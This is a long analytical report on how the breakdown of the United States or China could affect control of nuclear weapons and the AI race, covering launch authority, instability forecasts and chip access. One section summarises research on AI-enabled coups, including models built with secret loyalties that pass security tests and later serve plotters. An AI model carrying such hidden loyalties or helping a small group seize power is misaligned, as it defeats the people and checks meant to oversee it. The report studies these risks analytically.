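# How the breakdown of a nuclear-armed, AI-leading state could affect nuclear safety and the AI race

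## Background: state breakdown, control of nuclear weapons and the AI race

State breakdown is a government's loss of undisputed control over its territory or armed forces, through a coup, a divided army, civil war or dissolution. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Two of them, the United States and China, are also AI-leading states, meaning that their developers are at or near the frontier of AI capability. If either country broke down, it would become uncertain who commands and guards its warheads, what will happen to its AI companies, and whether their foreign competitors will speed up or slow down.

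No nuclear-armed state has yet gone through a full civil war, with its army split and rival governments claiming the country, though Russia has fought separatists in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan have fought long insurgencies. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects four less severe cases: the generals' revolt in French Algeria in 1961, China's Cultural Revolution, the Soviet collapse, and Pakistan's recurrent instability since the 1980s. Tertrais observes that scholars had written much about nuclear accidents and nuclear crises but far less about political crises inside nuclear states. Sokolski warns against drawing too much from the cases, because each depended on particular people, some of whom may now have an interest in embellishing or lying.

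There is no comparable record for AI, because no country with leading AI developers has broken down. Claims about what would happen to chips, companies and foreign rivals therefore rest on argument, modelling and how the industry behaves in normal times.

### Four forms of breakdown

In a coup or a disputed succession, two groups claim the same office while most of the state keeps working and many officials wait to see who wins. When French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, France had a nuclear device at its test site in the Algerian desert, and for a few days it was unclear whose orders the people in charge of it would follow.

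An army divides when its units stop taking orders from the same commanders, with or without open fighting. China came close to this after 1966, when Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution against much of his own establishment. According to Tertrais, two factions divided the country's main nuclear research centre between them, and there were power struggles within the Second Artillery Corps, the newly created missile force.

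Civil war means sustained fighting between organised sides that each hold territory. The American Civil War of 1861–65 is a clear example. The seceding states took over most of the federal forts and arsenals on their soil, largely before the serious fighting began.

In a dissolution, several successor states replace the old one, as when the Soviet Union became fifteen countries in 1991. This need not involve much violence. The weapons stay where they are, which can leave them spread across several of the new states.

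These forms of breakdown overlap. A coup that half the army rejects has already divided the army, and if the two sides keep fighting, it becomes a civil war. The forms are still worth distinguishing because they strain different controls. A disputed succession mainly creates doubt about whose orders count, a divided army creates doubt about the guards' loyalty, and a dissolution may leave even the ownership of the weapons in dispute.

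An authoritarian takeover in which the government keeps control of its forces is different from state breakdown. In 1975 Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and postponed elections in India, which had tested a nuclear device the year before, but the army obeyed a single government throughout. Such a takeover has little effect on the security of warheads. Its dangers come from how a secure government uses its power, and they need a separate analysis. A coup by a united army is similar. Pakistan's military has repeatedly pushed civilian governments aside, but the observers Sokolski cites worry that the military itself might one day split.

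### How states control nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to order the use of nuclear weapons or prevent it. It includes launch authority, the recognised right to order nuclear use, and custody, the physical possession and guarding of warheads and the material to make them. Different people or organisations often hold the two. For example, American bombs at European airbases are meant for allied aircraft to deliver, but the US Air Force keeps custody of them.

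The ability to launch is separate from both of these. Tertrais writes that until the early 1990s, commanders of American and Soviet missile submarines could technically fire without outside input, although they had no authority to do so on their own judgement. British submarine commanders still could when he wrote. The people who receive an order must also be able to recognise that it comes from someone with authority. In the early years of the French arsenal, Charles de Gaulle thought his voice was distinctive enough for his commanders to recognise an order from him.

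Every system for controlling nuclear weapons faces what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. The weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never be used otherwise. Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver describe the conflict between these aims in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). Giving field commanders advance permission to fire makes retaliation more certain, because an enemy can no longer prevent it by killing the leader, but it also removes layers of approval and so makes unwanted use more likely. Strict central control makes unwanted use less likely, but it slows the response and makes retaliation more vulnerable to a strike on the leadership. Tertrais thinks actual procedures have tended to err on the side of "always".

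Arceneaux and Feaver also point out that every nuclear-armed state must at some stage give officers in the field the ability to use its weapons, because those officers must ultimately deliver them. Under delegative control, the state does this in peacetime. Under conditional control it does so early in a crisis, as forces mobilise, and under assertive control only late, after significant fighting. They developed this scheme for confrontations between states. Applied to a state in internal trouble, it suggests that a government that collapses when it faces no foreign crisis may leave most of its warheads under central control, while one that collapses during a war abroad may already have passed the ability to fire them to officers in the field. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists ways a nuclear war might start without any decision by the leadership, including use by a field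 commander who believes it essential or who holds pre-delegated authority.

The main technical answer to the dilemma is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the warhead without a code. It was developed in response to poor custody. In 1960, according to Tertrais, a committee of the US Congress discovered that American nuclear weapons in Europe were protected against theft or misuse by only one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The lock lets a government leave a weapon with a soldier it has doubts about, because the soldier can't use the weapon without the code.

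These locks have fairly serious limits, however. Coverage was patchy for decades, and in the early 1980s about half of the American arsenal in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks. A lock does not prevent theft, and a warhead that the thief cannot fire still contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Sokolski also notes that people with enough authority or access can override or bypass such protections. In a breakdown, those are the people in dispute. If two claimants to power, or their staffs, both have the codes, either side can unlock the weapons.

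### The dispersal trade-off

Deciding where to keep nuclear weapons raises a similar difficulty. A few well-guarded storage sites are easy to watch over, but they leave an enemy with only a few targets to destroy. Moving warheads to mobile launchers, submarines and extra airfields increases the number of targets and makes them harder to locate. However, Press (2019) explains in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that if the dispersed units can fire only with the senior leadership's cooperation, an enemy can stop them all from firing by striking the leadership. Dispersal therefore protects the force only if the units can launch without the leadership, which raises the risk of unauthorised use.

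Dispersal carries other risks. In the Narang and Sagan volume, Christopher Clary points to the danger of accidents when missiles are on the roads and nuclear-armed aircraft are using unfamiliar airfields. He adds that visible preparations for dispersal may tempt an opponent to strike while the weapons are still in their peacetime bases. Each additional convoy and base also needs reliable guards, and gives a disloyal officer or an armed band another opportunity to seize a weapon.

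This is familiar from the literature on war between states, where the threat comes from outside. Tertrais writes that weapons survive an attack best when they are dispersed and moved, but are most secure when they are concentrated and kept still. In a breakdown, the balance shifts toward concentration, because a government that fears its own troops has reason to keep the warheads with a few of its most trusted people. That makes the warheads easier for a foreign rival to destroy, so a government that fears both its troops and a rival has no arrangement that is safe against both.

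Present arsenals differ greatly in this respect. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the following estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while stored warheads would need some preparation before use. Retired warheads are intact but await dismantling. A dash means none, a negligible number or no available figure.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
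|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

These are estimates from public information, and they have become harder to check since the expiry in February 2026 of the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic deployments. The Chinese figure for deployed warheads is especially uncertain, but the contrast between the two AI-leading states would hold even if the estimates were well off. China keeps the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, in central and regional storage, so in a Chinese breakdown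 the loyalty of the storage guards would matter most. The United States has more than a thousand warheads on missiles in silos and submarines, and perhaps 100 to 120 bombs at airbases in Europe.

Besides finished weapons, the United States guards nearly 20,000 plutonium pits, the cores of dismantled or future warheads, at a single plant in Texas. China may be moving towards the American pattern. According to the US Defense Department, it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, though there is no public evidence that they carry nuclear warheads.

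### What an AI lead consists of

AI matters to this subject mainly because states and companies compete over it. Its role in nuclear launch systems seems small so far. Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear forces use AI mainly for support work, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, not for launch authority.

A lead is the capability gap between the first and second competitors in a race. It depends on several things that a breakdown could affect separately. One is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. For example, Washington restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres on 19 November. People familiar with the matter later said that the developer Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost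 that access entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. They are far easier to move than the machines that produced them. The same newspaper describes a forthcoming Chinese model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up about six terabytes and fit on one large hard disk. Running a model of that size for many users would still take compute.

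Skilled people and money make up the rest. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, excluding state funding. Some of China's AI capability may come from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the answers of a more capable one). On that account, a follower might benefit from the leader's trouble but would also lose a source of its own capability.

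The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar average gap of seven months for Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has closed almost completely, and The Next Web puts the remaining difference at 2.7 per cent. This conflicts less with an eight-month lead than it appears to, since a few points on a benchmark may correspond to several months of work. The gap also varies by task. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one set of front-end coding tests, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. But UK AISI / CAISI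 (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found the same model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. Eight months is a reasonable rough estimate of the gap for publicly released models.

An AI race is competition in which developers or states trade caution for speed because they fear that a rival will get there first. The size of the lead matters because the leader can use it for safety work. A company eight months ahead could in principle delay a release to test the model and secure its weights and still remain ahead, but a two-week lead would be too short for this. That is why tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down, which can't be inferred from the present gap. The breakdown of an AI-leading state would change both the lead and the fear of being beaten, for reasons unrelated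 to anyone's research.

### From breakdown to global risk

The effects of a breakdown would probably overlap, but they have a rough order. Once authority is in dispute, officers have to decide whose launch order is valid. If the army then divides, the guards at bases and storage sites have to take sides, which puts custody of the weapons at risk. If the country breaks up, successor states may inherit warheads, and foreign buyers may acquire weapons material and hire the people who know how to use it.

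Foreign governments would act before the outcome was clear. A rival might consider attacking or seizing the nuclear weapons, and allies that had relied on the broken state for protection might want weapons of their own. The broken state's AI companies would face losses of staff, power, chips and perhaps model weights, and developers elsewhere would have to judge whether they now had more time or less. Existing arms races and agreements would also change over the following years. The end of the Soviet Union is the only large precedent for this. How much these effects add to the danger of global catastrophe depends on how they combine. State breakdown is a risk factor, meaning that it may not be a global catastrophe itself but makes one more likely.

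## How states break down, and how often

The best-known statistical study of state failure is *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010). In it, the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of scholars and analysts, tried to identify which apparently stable countries would be in serious trouble two years later.

### The Task Force model

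The outcome they forecast is broader than state breakdown. It includes civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths in total and 100 a year, genocides and mass killings of political opponents, and "adverse regime changes". A regime change counts as adverse if central institutions suddenly lose their authority, or if the country falls six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). A bloodless coup against an elected government can therefore count. The contested dissolution of the Soviet Union also counts, but Czechoslovakia's negotiated split in 1993 does not.

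The researchers found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people, or about three a year worldwide. An episode began in 1.9 per cent of some 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Because onsets are rare, the researchers used a method that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. They matched each of the 117 onsets with usable data to three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same time, then looked for differences that already existed two years before the onset.

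The model needed only four variables, of which regime type was the most powerful. Partial democracies with factionalism had odds of instability about 37 times those of full autocracies and about 14 times those of full democracies. A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but either the elections are not fully free and fair or political participation is not fully open. Factionalism is polarised, winner-take-all competition between blocs. The other three variables were infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. Inequality, recession, ethnic diversity and oil dependence were not significant once the model included these four.

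The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coders treat low-level violence as one sign of factionalism, so the model might partly use violence to predict violence. In response, Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and civil violence. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which answers the objection fairly well.

The model sorted about 80 per cent of both the unstable and the stable cases correctly, but this figure overstates how useful it is for predicting onsets. In the most demanding test, the researchers ranked every eligible country for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 came in countries that the model had placed in the top fifth for risk. But the top fifth also contained 233 country-years with no onset, so an onset followed only about 7 per cent of the time. The remaining countries had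 3 onsets in 995 country-years, so the risk was more than twenty times higher in the top fifth.

In the paper's matched samples, 87 per cent of the cases in the highest tenth for risk went on to have an onset. This is not the chance that a high-risk country will fail, because a quarter of the cases in those samples were onsets by design, compared with about one in fifty in the real world.

The model's predictive power has also declined. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that it peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the original test, and has been relatively poor since. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

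The model is also harder to apply to rich nuclear powers because its data included almost no comparable cases. Goldstone and colleagues classed all members of the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies, as full democracies, so a rich country that had become a factional partial democracy would be nearly outside their data. The two-year horizon is also short. Accuracy fell to 75 per cent when they used data from four years before the onset of instability, and they offered no forecasts for the decades over which people usually discuss catastrophic risk.

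Their list of episodes allows a rough count for the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Five episodes began in a state that already had nuclear weapons: China in 1966 and 1988, Britain in 1971, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Russia in 1994. Together, the five states had nuclear weapons for about 231 country-years between 1955 and 2003, so episodes began at a rate of about 2.2 per cent a year, close to the world average.

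Most of these episodes did not endanger a nuclear arsenal. The British one, for example, is the conflict in Northern Ireland, during which nobody doubted who controlled Britain's warheads. Only the Cultural Revolution and the Soviet collapse clearly put control of nuclear weapons in question, along with one event missing from the list, the 1961 generals' revolt in Algiers. Three events in 231 country-years is a rate of 1.3 per cent per country per year, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.8 per cent. France was the only democracy among the three, and its constitution was then less than three years old.

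### Walter's 4 per cent

Barbara Walter, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, joined the Task Force in 2017 and brought its findings to a wide audience with her book *How Civil Wars Start*. In *Book Talk* (2022), an interview with IGCC, her university's institute on global conflict, she named two warning signs of civil war: anocracy, which is government between democracy and autocracy, and the rise of politicians who mobilise people along ethnic, religious or racial lines. She estimates that a country with both has a 4 per cent chance of civil war each year, according to the National Press Foundation.

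Walter added that the risk "goes up by 4%" every year the features persist. This is better read as a constant annual chance of 4 per cent, with the cumulative chance growing each year. If the annual chance is *p*, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For ten years at 4 per cent, that is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34 per cent. Read literally, the statement would mean an annual chance of 4 per cent in the first year, 8 in the second and 12 in the third, making war within ten years about 92 per cent likely. Nothing in the Task Force's published results supports that reading.

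The result depends heavily on the annual rate. The rates in the table below do not all measure the same event, so the table mainly illustrates this dependence.

| Annual chance | Basis | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Any instability, countries outside the Task Force model's top fifth, 1995–2004 | 3% |
| 0.5% | Illustrative low rate for a rich democracy | 5% |
| 1.3% | Control of an arsenal in doubt, five nuclear powers, 1955–2003 | 12% |
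| 1.9% | Any instability, all countries, 1955–2003 | 17% |
| 4% | Civil war, Walter's figure for countries with both features | 34% |

The 34 per cent figure applies only to a country that keeps both features for the whole decade. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity scores, put the United States at +5 at the end of 2020, just inside the anocratic range, but moved it back to +8 for 2021. By that score, the United States had already left Walter's high-risk group when her book came out in January 2022.

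Even inside the group, 4 per cent would probably be too high for the United States, because it is an average over countries that are mostly much poorer. In the Task Force model, a country at the 75th percentile for infant mortality had nearly seven times the odds of instability of one at the 25th, and American infant mortality is low by world standards. The United States also has only two land neighbours, so it can't meet the condition about conflict in four bordering states. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2002) had earlier found that ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more prone to civil war after controlling for income. Diversity is therefore not a warning sign in itself, although political parties built on identity may be.

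Walter is more cautious than many people who quote her. She acknowledges that the Task Force did not study the United States, and she told KPBS (2025) that she did not think the country was on a precipice.

Walter's most detailed critic is the economist and political scientist Christopher Blattman, in *Why I do not expect a civil war in America* (Blattman, 2022). He doubts the downgrade to +5, which put the United States level with Somalia while Hungary, the usual example of democratic decline, kept a perfect 10. He also points out that the Task Force's calculations included instability in only one advanced democracy, Britain. A review of Walter's book in The Irish Times similarly criticizes "false objectivity". The American score fell during Reconstruction, when Black Americans in the South gained political rights, and rose when Reconstruction ended in 1877.

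Blattman also argues that civil war is ruinous for everyone, so even bitter enemies usually prefer to "loathe one another in peace". *The United States is not headed for civil war* (Blattman, 2022) cites a study of pairs of ethnic groups in Africa and Eastern Europe, in which no more than 1 in 1,000 pairs turned violent in a given year. A country can contain many such pairs, so the rate per country would be higher. An American militia would also face a powerful state that has good intelligence and arrests individuals while leaving their neighbours alone. British forces in Northern Ireland often did the opposite, which drove recruits to the insurgents.

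This seems right about insurgents who face a united state, but it is much less reassuring if the state itself divides. Blattman says he would worry if the armed forces and security agencies were more polarised. Walter expects any new American civil war to consist of guerrilla attacks and terror against civilians, and rules out a battlefield war between two uniformed armies. Guerrilla war and terror could kill many people without putting the chain of command in doubt, so for nuclear weapons it matters more whether the army would split.

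### Why coup-proofed armies can still split

Rulers who fear a coup commonly promote officers for loyalty, keep potential plotters away from the capital, and create presidential guards and parallel forces to balance the regular army. *Trading Coups for Civil War* (Powell 2014) presents evidence that such efforts raise the risk of civil war.

A regime that is well protected against coups can still lose part of its army to what Theodore McLauchlin, a political scientist at the Université de Montréal, calls an army-splinter rebellion. A coup has to be quick. Its plotters need to be near the centre of power and to convince other officers that they speak for the whole military, and coup-proofing makes both difficult. According to Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping*, which summarises McLauchlin's paper on these rebellions, excluded officers can instead build networks gradually, out of the ruler's sight,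 and start a rebellion with the troops they command. Examples include Lebanon in 1976 and Libya and Syria in 2011.

McLauchlin finds the danger of a split greatest in personalist regimes, where power belongs to one leader more than to a party or an institution. Withdrawing foreign support from a unifying leader can also set off a split. Inkstick reports that military splits account for about 11 per cent of armed takeovers, coups for 13 per cent and forces outside the military for 75 per cent, but doesn't make clear whether these figures include failed attempts. *Armed group formation in civil war* (Shesterinina, 2024) treats splinters from the state as a separate type of armed group, alongside those that grow out of mass movements and those that begin as insurgencies on a country's periphery.

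It is harder to know how much of this is causal, because rulers coup-proof when they already feel threatened, and whatever threatens them may also produce civil wars. The examples are also weak states compared with the nuclear powers. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on poverty, and democracy ratings don't capture it. Two equally repressive governments may face quite different risks if one is run by a cohesive party and the other by a single ruler who has set his security forces against each other.

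McLauchlin has also proposed applying the idea to the United States. According to a description of his research project published by Mitacs, a Canadian research organisation, an American civil war would probably begin with state disintegration and a split in the army. The description gives no estimate of how likely such a war is.

### The United States, China and Russia in 2025 and 2026

The main democracy ratings for the United States all fell in 2025, though by different amounts. The first three rows below come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026), and the last from the Center for Systemic Peace.

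| Rating | Scale | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | Category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 90 | 84 | 81 | Free |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0 to 10 | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | Flawed democracy |
| Polity | −10 to +10 | +10 | In transition | 0 | Not a democracy |

Pew compares three ratings of democracy in the United States. The rating from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that surveys country experts, fell much more than those from Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, mainly because Congress and the courts have become weaker checks on the president. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) quotes V-Dem's judgement that the speed of the decline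 is unprecedented in modern history. Pew notes that some academics dispute such ratings and others defend them.

Polity, the scale the Task Force and Walter relied on, is the outlier. The Center for Systemic Peace records a "Presidential Coup" on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office after winning an election, and codes his executive authority as unlimited. It connects the change to a July 2024 Supreme Court ruling that gave presidents broad legal immunity. Polity's US score deserves less weight than the others. The Center lost its US government funding in 2020 and has put regular updates on hold, which is why Pew leaves Polity out of its charts.

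Blattman's objection to the ratings has weakened somewhat since 2022, because three organisations with different methods now agree on the direction. His view that democratic norms could erode without a war has held up better. Polity codes the United States as having already had an adverse regime change, the kind of event the Task Force set out to forecast, but one government still commands the armed forces. The ratings measure only authoritarian turns, which can happen without the state breaking down.

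Evidence about the American military's cohesion is mostly commentary. The writer Max Boot argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the administration was undermining the apolitical professionalism of the armed forces, and Tom Nichols wrote in *The Atlantic* of a dangerous new moment in civil-military relations. The Washington Examiner's *No, Trump is not creating a civil-military crisis* rejects that view. In Pew's March 2026 survey, 69 per cent of Americans were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working, including 86 per cent of Democrats and 51 per cent of Republicans. Such figures are weak evidence about violence, so the argument that American destabilisation is a neglected global risk can't rest on them.

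Democracy ratings are even less informative about China, which is already a full autocracy and has little democracy to lose. The Task Force model puts full autocracies in its safest category. Yet the Task Force's list includes three Chinese episodes, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three years of its first competitive elections, so an autocracy's low risk may last only as long as the regime stays closed.

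The more relevant signs in China concern the army. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Communist Party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. In January 2026 it announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. These purges may mean that Xi Jinping is secure enough to remove anyone, or that he distrusts officers he promoted himself. On McLauchlin's account, both could be true, since a leader who concentrates power may prevent a coup but make a later split more likely. China's armed forces have not openly divided, and there is no reliable index for converting the purges into an annual probability of breakdown.

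Of the three countries, Russia most closely fits McLauchlin's description of a vulnerable regime. Its rule is highly personal, and it recently faced an armed challenge, when the Wagner mercenary company mutinied in June 2023. But Russia is not an AI-leading state, so its breakdown would mainly affect nuclear safety.

In the United States, the risk of a breakdown that divides the armed forces seems closer to 0.5 per cent a year than to 4 per cent. This judgement is based on weak evidence. It gives some weight to the falling ratings, but more to the fact that no rich democracy with a professional army has had such a split in recent decades. The range for China is at least as wide.

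### Whether AI raises the odds

These rates all come from a world without advanced AI, and there are two main arguments that AI could raise them. The first concerns educated workers. Peter Turchin, who studies long cycles of political instability, argues that societies become unstable when living standards fall, the state weakens and too many ambitious people compete for too few elite positions. In 2010 he forecast growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the following decade. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* revisits that forecast and describes the model behind it, which combines the three pressures into a single indicator of political stress.

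AI might add to this competition. If it replaces lawyers, programmers and managers faster than new positions appear, many people with education, contacts and high expectations will lose status at the same time. They are better placed than the very poor to organise a movement or lead a faction. Walter similarly argues that the groups that start civil wars are often losing a dominant position.

There is little evidence for the full chain from automation to instability. Turchin's model describes elite competition in general and was built before current AI, so applying it to automation is an extension of the model. Goldstone and colleagues found no separate effect of inequality or recession in the Task Force's data. This counts against a simple path from lost jobs to civil war, but only weakly, because the data contain nothing like a rapid loss of professional work across a rich country. Goldstone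 and colleagues also concluded that divisions among elites are what allow insurgencies to succeed, and mass displacement of professionals could deepen those divisions. Generous compensation or fast growth could prevent much of the unrest.

The second argument is that AI could let a very small group seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that coups have always needed many people. Soldiers must move, officials must carry out orders and technicians must keep services running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI that can do their work would remove this check.

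Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into their models, so that military systems pass security tests and later act for the plotters. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to much more capable AI and use it for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and planning until nobody could resist them. They propose audits for secret loyalties, rules against illegitimate use, and access to the best systems for several independent bodies.

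No one has carried out such a coup, so this is an argument about future capabilities. The first two routes also require governments to hand over much of their military and administrative work to AI, and nuclear forces, at least, still seem to use AI mainly for support. The third could come sooner, because it depends on a capability gap within a single project and does not need robot soldiers.

Even if the argument is correct, it does not clearly imply that state breakdown is more likely. A coup that succeeded at once would be an authoritarian takeover, with the arsenal still under unified control. A fully automated army might even be less likely to split than a human one, because it would have no disaffected officers. Breakdown is more likely if the coup only partly succeeds, for example if automated units obey the plotters while human units remain loyal to the constitution.

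The transition might also be risky. Officers who expect AI to replace them would know that they would soon lose their power to resist, and some might act while they still had troops. This resembles the coup-proofing problem that Powell and McLauchlin describe, with AI systems in place of the presidential guard.

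## Who can order a nuclear launch when authority is disputed

An officer who receives a nuclear launch order has to be confident that it came through the proper channel with the right codes, and that the person who gave it was entitled to do so. Checking the codes can establish in seconds whether the order is genuine, but not whether the person who gave it had the authority. This rarely matters, because everyone normally agrees who the leader is. In a coup or a disputed succession, however, officers might receive an order with valid codes from someone who no longer holds the office, or a lawful order from someone who has lost the codes.

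### How an American order reaches the crews

In the United States, launch authority belongs to the president alone. No law requires him to consult anyone, and he can give the order even if every adviser objects. *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this arrangement to August 1945. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote that the next bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". The National Security Council made the rule formal policy in 1948. Harry Truman wanted the rule as a restraint on the military, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Later the usual justification became speed, since a president who needs nobody's agreement can respond before incoming missiles land.

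The table below traces a launch order from start to finish. The middle column is based on Knight-Boyle's description, which assumes nobody disputes who is president. The right-hand column is inference, because the published procedure does not cover rival claimants to the presidency.

| Step | Normal procedure | If two people claim the presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The Pentagon's command centre connects the president with senior officers and advisers. During a missile attack he might have less than ten minutes to decide. | The officers who set up the call must decide whom to include, which already means taking a side. |
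| Choice of strike | A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a case containing strike options and communications equipment. | The aide can accompany only one claimant. The other might still reach a command centre by another line. |
| Proof of identity | The president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". | The code shows who has the card, which may not be the lawful president. |
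| Transmission | The command centre sends an encrypted message of about 150 characters, including codes that unlock the weapons. This can take one minute. | Senior officers can ask questions or refuse. Nobody further down has enough information to judge the dispute. |
| Launch | Crews compare the message with codes in a locked safe. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. | Crews cannot tell which claimant gave the order, and would probably obey a message with valid codes. |

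Holding the nuclear authentication card does not reliably show who the rightful president is. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw his card away with his clothes, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months.

The decision would therefore fall to a few senior officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Individual missile crews would find it hard to block a launch. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to fire them, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three refused.

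American officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but their legal training is about whether a strike is necessary and proportionate and whether it distinguishes military targets from civilians. This gives them little help in deciding which of two claimants is president. Disobeying a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty, and Peter Feaver told a Senate hearing in 2017 that officers presume orders from the chain of command to be legal. A claimant who controlled the top of the chain would benefit from that presumption.

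The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the Constitution partly settles who has authority. It lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to serve, which makes the vice-president acting president at once. If the president then declares himself fit, the vice-president and a cabinet majority have four days to object, after which Congress normally has 21 days to decide. This gives officers a rule to follow, but two people could still dispute the presidency for more than three weeks while the missiles remained on alert.

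Civilian control is incomplete even when only the president can order a launch. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out that sole authority gives great influence to whoever supplies the president's information, which is mainly the military. If the presidency were in dispute, this influence would probably grow, because officers would choose which claimant to warn and brief.

### Russia's three consoles and China's collective decision

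Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a Cheget, a portable console for discussing and authorising a launch. The Soviet Union introduced the consoles in 1983 as part of a launch-control system called Kazbek. According to Tertrais, some sources say that all three holders must agree to a launch, together with the commander of one of the strategic forces, but most informed sources say that any one holder is enough.

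Nikolai Sokov's chapter on Soviet weapons in Sokolski and Tertrais describes a ranked system instead. The Soviet president's console had priority. The other two consoles could authorise a launch only if the forces were already on heightened alert and the president's console had been out of contact for a long time. Sokov thinks that Russia inherited this system largely unchanged.

The disagreement matters if the presidency is in dispute. If all three holders must agree, any of them can block a launch, and a divided leadership might be unable to fire. If one is enough, up to three people could each start a nuclear war. In Sokov's account, anyone who can cut the president off from his console can eventually take over his power to launch.

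Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman, describe a further step in the Soviet system, in which the general staff had to turn the leader's permission into a direct command. Such a step would let the general staff refuse a claimant. The general staff might also be able to launch without a claimant's permission, since Tertrais writes that a Russian launch does not technically require any input from the president. He cites some testimony that people well below the top of the hierarchy have the technical ability to launch. The prime minister is supposed to be second-in-command but has no console. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian expert on nuclear policy, proposed giving him the console held by the chief of the general staff, but the proposal was not adopted.

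China has not published its launch procedure. Tertrais thinks a group of top party and military leaders would probably make the decision together. Requiring a joint decision could prevent a single claimant from ordering a launch, but it could also divide the group. The purges of 2025 and 2026 have removed senior generals who would presumably have taken part, leaving fewer people to make the decision.

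Because China keeps most warheads away from its missiles, an order would also have to pass through more organisations than in the United States. In the same volume, Mark Stokes describes 22 Base, a separate unit that looks after the central stockpile and lends small numbers of warheads to missile regiments. A claimant might therefore need the cooperation of storage staff, transport units and missile crews. That makes a sudden launch by one faction difficult, though it would be easier if China kept warheads on its new silo-based missiles.

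### The Soviet coup of August 1991

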